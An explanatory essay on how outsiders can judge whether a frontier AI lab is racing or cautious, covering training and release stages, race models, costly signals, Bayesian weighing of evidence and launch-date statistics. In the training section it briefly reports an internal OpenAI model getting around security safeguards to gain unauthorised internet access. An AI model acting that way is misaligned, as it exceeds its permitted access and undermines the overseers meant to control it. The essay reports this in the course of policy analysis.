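# How to Tell a Racing AI Lab from a Cautious One: The Observable Indicators

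## What do "racing" and "cautious" mean for an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), Alberto judged that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up. Much of the public argument about caution concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

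Several AI companies warn that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, yet they build it. They explain that careful developers need to be at the frontier, but a company that only wanted to win would be there too. *Racing* means giving up caution to gain or keep a lead over rivals. *Safety-motivated frontier presence*, or being "cautious" for short, means staying near the frontier for the sake of safety research, influence or example, and accepting delay when safety requires it. Both terms describe what a lab does when speed and safety conflict, and much of that happens before the public hears of a model.

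### From training run to release

Work on a new model begins with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Outsiders can watch data centres go up and read about chip orders and funding rounds, but they cannot see when a run starts, how large it is or what the company plans to do with the result. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will see the day the run begins. It did find a partial check in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators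 before listing its shares. Anthropic had already told investors there in October of a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that there was a delay, but less confident about its length.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can carry out long pieces of work. Outsiders can see almost none of it unless the lab reports it. For example, the public knows about OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training its most capable models because OpenAI disclosed it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained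 unauthorised internet access.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff and systems use a model, often before any customer has it. Much of this use goes into building the next model. OpenAI claims that its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk. Outsiders get such figures when a company chooses to release them, but they do not learn when internal use of a given model started or what tasks it was used for. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that this delay could grow over time. The promise exempts work on alignment (making models behave as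 their developers intend), security and safety. As Tech Trenches noted, the company itself decides which research is exempt, so the rule means little to an outsider unless somebody inside can check it.

Testing overlaps with internal use. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that it misbehaves. A lab's safety framework sets out how it should respond to a bad result. These published rules state which capabilities require which safeguards and when the lab would stop. Anthropic, for example, sorts its models into AI safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels of biology laboratories. 80,000 Hours points out a weakness of all such frameworks: each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds at will.

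A third-party evaluator is an outside body, such as the non-profit research group METR, that tests a lab's models or examines its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give "embedded" evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could examine training processes as well as finished models. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic says it has since begun working with such evaluators. For most models, though, the public still sees only the lab's summary of its tests and whatever an evaluator publishes, not the tests that went unreported or whether a worrying result changed anyone's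 plans.

A lab normally publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's capabilities and the safety tests it went through. The card is often the most detailed public record of the model, but the company with the most to gain from the release writes it. The law now requires some disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names statutes in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported as part of a push to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

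Release is the stage that everyone can see. Outsiders can record the date and terms of access, and test the model themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which makes models from different companies and years roughly comparable. The ECI does not help outsiders assess a model that a company keeps unreleased. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company described that choice in March 2023, after it had begun to deploy Claude. Outsiders can see little evidence of this kind of restraint, or of haste, at the time it happens.

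### Why the labs say they are at the frontier

The account of the withheld Claude comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which is also the company's fullest early argument for building large models. The paper gives four reasons: the most serious hazards may arise only in systems near human level; some safety methods work only on large models; researchers have to learn how those methods change as models grow; and if future models turn out to be very dangerous, persuasive evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models. These are reasons to study large models, but a safety group might be able to study somebody else's instead of building its own. Anthropic responds in a footnote that ordinary customer access is too shallow for interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The case for a safety-minded lab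 at the frontier depends on this response, which is arguably weaker now than in 2023. If embedded evaluators can have employee-like access to a company's models, some safety research might be possible on the same terms.

Anthropic also admitted that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers with models far behind the frontier. The company promised commitments that outsiders could read, and evaluation by an independent body. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the statement, Matuschak wrote that it did not discuss incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that a claim that they will resist needs an extended defence.

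OpenAI had reached a similar position for a different reason. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This argument is more about influence than research, although OpenAI later added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. In the charter, OpenAI also made an unusually concrete promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This would typically happen once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

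Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, gives the company's more recent reasons in *Our principles*. He wants general AI in as many hands as possible, and he defends "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing each level of capability so that society can adjust to it. On this view, frequent release is itself a safety measure. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that Altman does not repeat the promise to stop and assist, though the charter remained on OpenAI's website. OpenAI has also revised its formal mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the versions and found that the 2024 text had shrunk to a single sentence that did not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, tied the loss of the word "safely" to the company's conversion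 into a for-profit. The wording is weak evidence either way, since a company can easily delete or keep a word, and Altman's 2026 principles again mention safe systems and technical alignment.

Anthropic now puts more emphasis on influencing other labs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible, customers and recruits reward it, and competitors copy the practices. He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the method works better for the leading company and that leading accelerates the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then also racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and is drawing rivals into both races. He adds that, by Amodei's admission,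 a lab in second place could still get others to improve their practices.

People can reasonably disagree about how close to the frontier a lab must be to serve its stated purpose. Research needs models close to the best, but a lab could do it while always releasing second. Influence grows with a lead, so a lab that gives influence as its reason has a sincere motive to want the same lead a racing lab wants.

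### The same facts under both descriptions

Labs of both kinds have to raise money because frontier models are expensive, and both release often because investors and customers expect products. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, according to UA.News, and xAI raised $20 billion in a single private round. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* set that round beside Musk's and Amodei's support for a slower pace. Altman attributes OpenAI's very large purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity, but a company determined to dominate would make the same purchases and could give the same explanation.

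A lab's public calls for restraint do not show whether it is racing or cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, as Tech Trenches observed. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the release looks hypocritical only if the essay is read as a promise to stop releasing models. Alberto found reactions to the essay that ranged from calling it a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale to complaining that pacing falls far short of what the danger requires. Either kind of lab could also have made two statements in a November 2026 essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). They also said they favoured competition among many successful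 companies over "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

### What would make each description false

An AI lab is racing when a precaution is due but would slow it down or weaken its position against rivals, and it skips or weakens the precaution to protect that position. A lab that repeatedly faces this choice and lets a rival go ahead is not racing. A lab can also release a model every month without racing, if it completes its tests and has its safeguards ready before each release.

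Whatever its founders believe, a lab does not fit the description "safety-motivated frontier presence" if it accepts delays but produces few safety results that others can use and no practices worth copying, or if it produces excellent safety research but refuses to wait when its own test results warrant a delay.

Both tests depend on who decides that a precaution is due. If only the lab's own opinion counts, a reckless company with low standards would never qualify as racing. If a severe critic decides, almost every lab would; thezvi regards even Anthropic's "top" as woefully inadequate. A workable standard starts from the rules and promises the lab has published, and adds the precautions that comparable labs take or outside evaluators have asked for. This standard is still too lenient on labs that promise little, so what a lab promises matters as well as whether it keeps those promises.

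*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, includes the claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The post concludes that employees should treat Anthropic as a normal lab racing on capabilities. Under the definition above, releasing the best model is not in itself racing, but dropping a commitment to hold back in order to take the lead would be. The case therefore depends on whether those impressions amounted to a commitment, and an impression is much harder to check than a published rule.

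Some labs fit neither description. A lab may think the risks are small and move fast without giving up any precaution it believes in. If the risks are large, that lab is careless, but not necessarily racing. Another lab may never have had to choose between safety and its competitive position, so its record doesn't show which it would choose.

### Sincere labs that race, and labs that are cautious in places

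A lab's conduct at the frontier may not match its motive for being there. A company with purely commercial aims may test thoroughly because a disaster would drive away customers, and one that sincerely fears AI's dangers may still cut its testing short because a rival is about to release a model.

80,000 Hours explains how competition produces the second case. Each week that a company holds back, rivals can release something better and win its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all agree that slowing down would be safer. Automated research would make this worse. A month's pause now gives competitors about a month, but if a rival's AI systems could do all the work of AI research, the same pause might put a company several months of progress behind, and the gap would keep widening. OpenAI has made part of this argument itself. Diario TI's *OpenAI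 propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports its view that, without shared standards, a lab that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too. Amodei concludes that only law can make all labs comply.

A sincere lab under pressure would say these things, but so could a lab looking for an excuse. A lab that drops a needed precaution to keep its competitive position is racing, even if it wants that position for the sake of safety, because regret doesn't make an inadequately tested model any safer. The lab's motive does matter a good deal for the remedy. Rules that bind every company would let a reluctant lab slow down, while a lab that simply wants to win would look for ways around them.

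Caution can also be partial. According to Desmarais, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US government unfettered military access to its models, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The refusal was expensive, but it concerned how customers may use a model and is little evidence of how fast Anthropic builds the next one. Anthropic's delay of pretraining was also partial, since smaller-scale research continued. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its largest training run for some weeks to tighten security around its Astra model, then released Astra although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. thezvi thinks Anthropic is similarly uneven, sometimes doing the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes not. A lab may guard its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) very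 carefully and still rush its tests, and a single label for the whole company would hide one of those facts.

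## When does a lab's conduct count as evidence of its motives?

A lab's conduct is evidence of racing only if a cautious lab would have been less likely to do the same. To identify such conduct, a reader needs some idea of how competition changes a developer's choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this effect, which later economists have criticised and extended.

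### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

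In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds the AI, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

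Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety. With two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster.

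If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weaker teams take more risk. A team of capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its capability lead over the second team, divided by enmity. The table applies the formulas for all three cases to races with µ = 1.

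| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | Disaster risk if each team knows only its own | Disaster risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and a crowded race is less likely to have a weak winner. A larger µ lowers the danger in every case. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for all teams to take no precautions.

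Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Whether public or private knowledge is safer depends on enmity. The two carry equal risk in the first two rows of the table, and public knowledge is safer in the last two, but private knowledge is safer when enmity is at its maximum and µ is larger.

### What a close rival brings out

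The AI industry is closest to the case of public capabilities, since labs can test each other's products on release day, though they have to guess at rivals' unreleased models. In that case, the leader's safety level depends directly on its lead. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a rival narrows the gap to 0.1, the same leader, with the same values, lowers its safety level to 0.1. An outsider who had seen only the earlier period would have thought the team fairly careful.

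A racing lab can be expected to cut its precautions as a rival comes close. A cautious lab can be expected to cut them less, or to keep them and let the rival pass. This change is better evidence of a lab's motives than its level of precaution, because the level also depends on things that have little to do with racing. For example, a large company can afford more testers than a small one, and a company whose customers are banks may face stricter demands. Those circumstances change slowly, so comparing the same lab under light and heavy competition removes much of their effect. Even then, a lab may test for fewer days for reasons unrelated to competition, such as having automated its tests or releasing only a minor update.

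*Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers where OpenAI would save time if it released its next model three months earlier in response to a competitor. It could shorten pretraining, later training, safety testing or product testing. The new model has to beat the competitor's, so OpenAI is unlikely to cut training time, which leaves the two kinds of testing. The post expresses less concern about this model than about the precedent for later, more dangerous ones.

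The model also gives a reason not to infer much about a lab's motives from a cut in its precautions. The leader's safety level depends on the second team's enmity, not its own, because the leader can stop cutting once the second team would no longer gain by undercutting it, and that point depends on how badly the second team wants to win. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so the distinction doesn't affect their results, but it matters for judging motives. Even a leader that did not mind losing would cut its precautions, because its greater capability lets it win at a higher safety level than the rival could. A cut under pressure therefore does not show whether a lab races out of ambition or out of fear of what a rival would build.

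The same arithmetic supports refusing to cut safety. Take two teams with a gap of 0.1 and e = 1, and suppose the leader commits to full safety whatever happens. The rival needs to give up only slightly more than 0.1 of its own safety to win, so the race ends with a safety level just under 0.9. If the leader instead cuts safety to stay ahead, the race ends at 0.1. The leader loses the race by refusing to cut, but the chance of disaster falls from 90% to about 10%.

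### Labs that would stop if others did

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, object that each team in the older model chooses only once, so no team can watch a rival and respond. In their model, each of two firms keeps advancing its technology until it stops for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. While that risk is small compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large, each firm prefers to stop only if the other stops too.

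Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Even if both men meant it, their companies would still behave like racing labs until somebody stopped. A lab's response to a rival's visible slowdown is therefore better evidence of its motives than its failure to slow down first.

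Fudenberg and Koh also show that the outcome depends heavily on what the firms can see. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop no later than the point at which a firm would choose to stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops at that point knows that the other will see it and follow. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational and not a "crazy type" that never stops. In the version of the model built to study trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

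*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this argument with a model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because coming second is so bad for them. If either analysis is roughly right, continued building is poor evidence that a lab's leaders do not care about the danger.

All of these models concern disasters that hurt every competitor. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes this assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. But smaller accidents can hurt one company and help others. If a chatbot leaks customers' data, its maker loses business and rivals may gain, so even a company with no interest in safety has good reason to test for leaks. Precautions against harms that would fall mostly on other people are better evidence of a lab's motives.

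### Costly signals

Labs also try to show outsiders what they intend, but words alone are weak evidence. A costly signal is an act that supports a stated intention because it would be too costly for someone who did not hold that intention. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) explains that, among states, such a signal separates the resolved from the bluffers if the bluffers are unlikely to bear its cost. The size of the cost matters less than the difference between how willing sincere and insincere actors are to bear it.

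In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's CSET research centre apply four kinds of costly signal to AI. Quek derived the four kinds by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

- Tying hands means making a commitment that becomes expensive only if the sender breaks it. A lab might promise in public to test every model, for instance, and lose its reputation if it skipped one.
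- Sunk costs are costs that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, as when a lab takes on the long-term expense of letting others verify its systems.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back by acting as promised. CSET gives investment in more interpretable models as an example. A purer case would be a deposit that a lab gets back only if it completes its tests.

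Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find the four kinds. All four raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This is evidence about what persuades people, who can be wrong. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how governments judge their adversaries, argues that political leaders sometimes overlook costly signals in favor of less costly but more vivid information. The public may judge AI labs in the same way, giving more weight to a chief executive's worried essay than to a change in a testing schedule because the essay is more vivid.

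A determined sender can also fake some costly signals by accepting their costs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, because trust lets it reach a position from which it can dominate. It will therefore accept sunk and installment costs at least as willingly. Tying hands works better in principle, since it penalizes a state only for breaking its word, but the penalty has to exceed everything the state could gain by doing so.

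The analogy between labs and states holds only in part. Still, a lab that wants to win can use a reputation for caution to recruit staff and keep regulators away, so it too may be willing to make sacrifices to gain one. Patell and Guest describe two further problems that apply well to labs. In a "power shift", the sender becomes so strong that sacrifices that once looked large no longer matter to it. In a "type shift", the sender's intentions change. A penalty that would have hurt an AI company in 2023 may be trivial after its revenue has multiplied, and its founders may since have sold their shares or left. An old sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence of a lab's motives than a recent one.

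Some signals cost a rich company very little. A new $10 million testing centre would take about one eight-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering, and a racing lab could easily afford one too. A company could lose far more by delaying its best-selling model for a few weeks. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, so an outsider may misjudge how much a cost matters to the company.

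Other signals bring in money. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Whether or not she is right about Anthropic, if customers pay more for a model with a reputation for safety, spending on safety is profitable, and a purely commercial lab would do it too. Even a real sacrifice can benefit a lab later. NDTV reported that Anthropic lost its market lead by holding back the first Claude, but Amodei's account of that decision now helps the company look careful.

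CSET adds that some signals are unintentional, and these may be more useful than intentional ones. A lab will plan gestures that make it look good, but it has less control over how a court filing or a pattern of resignations makes it look.

### How much one observation should count

An observation should change a reader's mind in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the lab is racing divided by the probability of seeing it if the lab is cautious. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, which gives odds of 1 to 1, and then sees the lab do something that a racing lab would do with probability 0.6 and a cautious lab with probability 0.4. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives 1.5 to 1, so the probability that the lab is racing rises only slightly, from 50% to 60%.

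Hints add up if they are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of lab it is, seeing one does not make the others more or less likely. Starting from even odds, five independent observations that each multiply the odds of racing by 1.5 give about 7.6 to 1, or an 88% chance. If the five observations repeat one another, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Five newspaper articles based on the same leaked memo count as one observation. An early launch date, a short test period and a thin system card count as little more than one if they all result from the same hurried release. Most real collections of evidence lie between these extremes, which is a reason to prefer observations from different models, years and kinds of conduct.

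Occasions when a lab refrains from the conduct are also evidence. If a racing lab does it with probability 0.6, it refrains with probability 0.4, while a cautious lab refrains with probability 0.6. Each time the lab refrains, the odds that it is racing are therefore multiplied by two-thirds. Starting from even odds, a lab that did it three times and refrained twice would have odds of 1.5 to 1. Counting only the three times it did it would give 3.4 to 1.

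Rare conduct can be strong evidence of a lab's motives, but its absence is weak evidence. For example, a cautious lab might shelve a finished and profitable model over a safety concern in a given year with probability 0.2, and a racing lab with probability 0.02. Seeing a lab do this shifts the odds by 10 to 1 towards caution, more than the five independent hints shift them towards racing. Not seeing it shifts the odds by only about 1.2 to 1 towards racing, since most cautious labs would not have done it that year either.

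All these probabilities are invented, nobody has measured the real ones, and the conclusions can be sensitive to them. With 0.55 and 0.45 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, five independent observations give about 2.7 to 1 instead of 7.6 to 1. The starting odds matter too. A reader who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of caution ends up a little under two-thirds confident that the lab is racing after the five original observations. The arithmetic is mainly useful for making people ask how often a cautious lab would have done the same thing, which is easy to forget when the conduct looks bad.

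### Four tests for an indicator

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises concerns about whether a sender can fake signals of good intent, how context changes what those signals mean, and how their meaning drifts under perverse incentives.

A lab's conduct is evidence of its motives only if a racing lab would be more or less likely to act that way than a cautious one. Building a very large model doesn't distinguish them, because both kinds of lab do it. Releasing a model soon after a competitor may not either, if both labs had planned their dates months ahead. The strength of the evidence often depends on context. A short testing period is weak evidence of racing when no rival is near, but stronger evidence when one has just taken the lead.

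A lab's conduct counts as evidence of its motives only if outsiders can observe it or someone they trust can verify it. The date a lab starts using a new model in its own research would be very informative, but usually neither is possible. When a figure comes only from the lab, readers should also ask whether the lab would have published it if it had been embarrassing.

A lab's conduct counts as evidence of cautious motives only if a racing lab would have to give up a lot to imitate it. That loss should be measured relative to the racing lab's wealth, after subtracting whatever it gains in reputation. A racing lab gives up almost nothing by publishing an essay in favour of slowing down.

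An indicator must also stay informative once labs know they are being judged by it. Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, is usually summarized as saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose journalists began to rank labs by the number of days they test each model. At first the ranking might separate careful labs from hasty ones. But a hasty lab could soon raise its number by starting the count with an early version of the model, or by leaving a few tests running while it prepared the launch. Its precautions would not have improved, so the likelihood ratio of a long test period would move towards 1. Withholding a finished model while a rival sells a comparable one is harder to game, because a lab can do it only by giving up sales.

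## Do release dates show a lab reacting to its rivals?

Release dates are the easiest indicator to collect because anyone can record when a lab releases a model. The simplest measure is the number of days between one lab's launch and a rival's. Another is how long a model keeps the top score on an index before a better one appears. A third, which takes more work, is whether a lab reportedly changed a planned date, ideally with the old date, the new date and the reason. Only this third measure records a lab's decision. Two launches can be close by chance, and a short stay at the top shows that the frontier is crowded but not how any one lab behaves.

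A model's release date can vary with the source and with what counts as a release. 9to5Mac dates OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 12 November 2025, but Epoch AI's table of models dates it to the 13th. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to approved users on 3 September 2026 and to paying subscribers a day later, according to a comparison of models by Improvado, a marketing software company. In April 2026, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected partners instead of releasing it to the public, according to The Information. An analyst who counts previews and one who counts general releases could disagree by weeks about the gap between the same two models.

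### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI measured how long each model led its capability index, starting with GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

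Epoch counted a change in the lead whenever a new model took first place, even if the same company had made the previous leader. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" and took this as a sign of much fiercer competition. According to Epoch's scores and dates, the leaders from August 2025 to June 2026 were GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. All except Gemini 3 Pro, which led for 23 days, came from OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have led for a few minutes in February 2026. The models' short stays in first place during that period mostly reflect how often OpenAI improved on its own best model.

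Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change at the top, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 points to 160, but Epoch's analysis puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by about a third of a point. This is probably because Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, so a lab can gain or lose the lead without a new release. The choice of index matters as well. In September, another ranking, by Artificial Analysis, placed Claude Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra (Willison 2026).

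Short stays at the top show that the leading labs are under almost constant pressure, but not which labs give in to it. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that precautions will suffer under such pressure. Short stays also make it easy to mistake an ordinary launch for a reaction. If a new leader appears about every seven weeks, a model released on any day will usually come out within a month of a new leader.

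### How many close launches to expect by chance

Suppose two labs each release 12 models a year and choose their dates at random from 250 working days. That gives 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of releases, one from each lab, and each pair has a 1 in 250 chance of sharing a date. The expected number of shared launch days is 144 ÷ 250, or about 0.58 a year. For rare and roughly independent events, the chance of seeing none is e raised to the power of minus the expected number, which here is 56%. The two labs therefore have about a 44% chance of launching on the same day at least once a year, even if they ignore each other.

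Close dates are even more common. If a launch within two working days either side counts as a match, each release has five matching days instead of one, and the expected number of pairs rises to 144 × 5 ÷ 250, or about 2.9 a year. The chance of seeing none in a year is about 6%. Adding labs also produces more matches. Five labs make ten pairs, so at 12 releases each, we would expect almost six same-day matches a year by chance.

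The result depends on which releases count. If each of the two labs releases only four major models a year, the chance that they share a release day at least once in the year falls to about 6%, and the chance that they release within two working days of each other falls to about 27%. A coincidence between major releases is therefore more surprising than one between minor updates, as long as the analyst decides which releases are major before looking at the dates.

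In a rough check using the main releases in Epoch's table, OpenAI launched models on ten days and Anthropic on nine between July 2025 and June 2026. They shared two launch days. If the dates were random, they would share 0.36 days on average, and two or more only about 5% of the time. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

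That figure assumes that every weekday is equally popular, but six of OpenAI's ten launch days were Thursdays, and neither company launched anything on a Friday. Allowing for these preferences raises the expected number of shared days to 0.58 and the chance of two or more to about 12%. Three pairs of launch days fell within two working days of each other, against an expected 1.8, which is even less remarkable. The labs may sometimes pick a rival's launch day on purpose, but one year of dates is too little to establish that.

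### Four close launches

Dates alone can't show whether a particular launch was a reaction to a rival, so the reporting around it matters. The table lists four launches often read as moves against a rival.

| Launches | Gap | Reported change of date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (13 May 2024) and the opening of Google's I/O conference (14 May 2024) | 1 day | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) and GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 23 days | Reports that GPT-5.2 would come sooner than expected; OpenAI denied that it was a response |
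| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (both 5 February 2026) | Minutes | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 2 days | OpenAI had earlier delayed Astra |

Google announces the date of I/O, its annual developer conference, well in advance. OpenAI could therefore have picked the day before it to take attention away from Google, using a model that was already finished. That choice would show that OpenAI cares about publicity, but cautious companies care about publicity too.

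The case of GPT-5.2 is much better documented. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025) reports that Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal evaluations.

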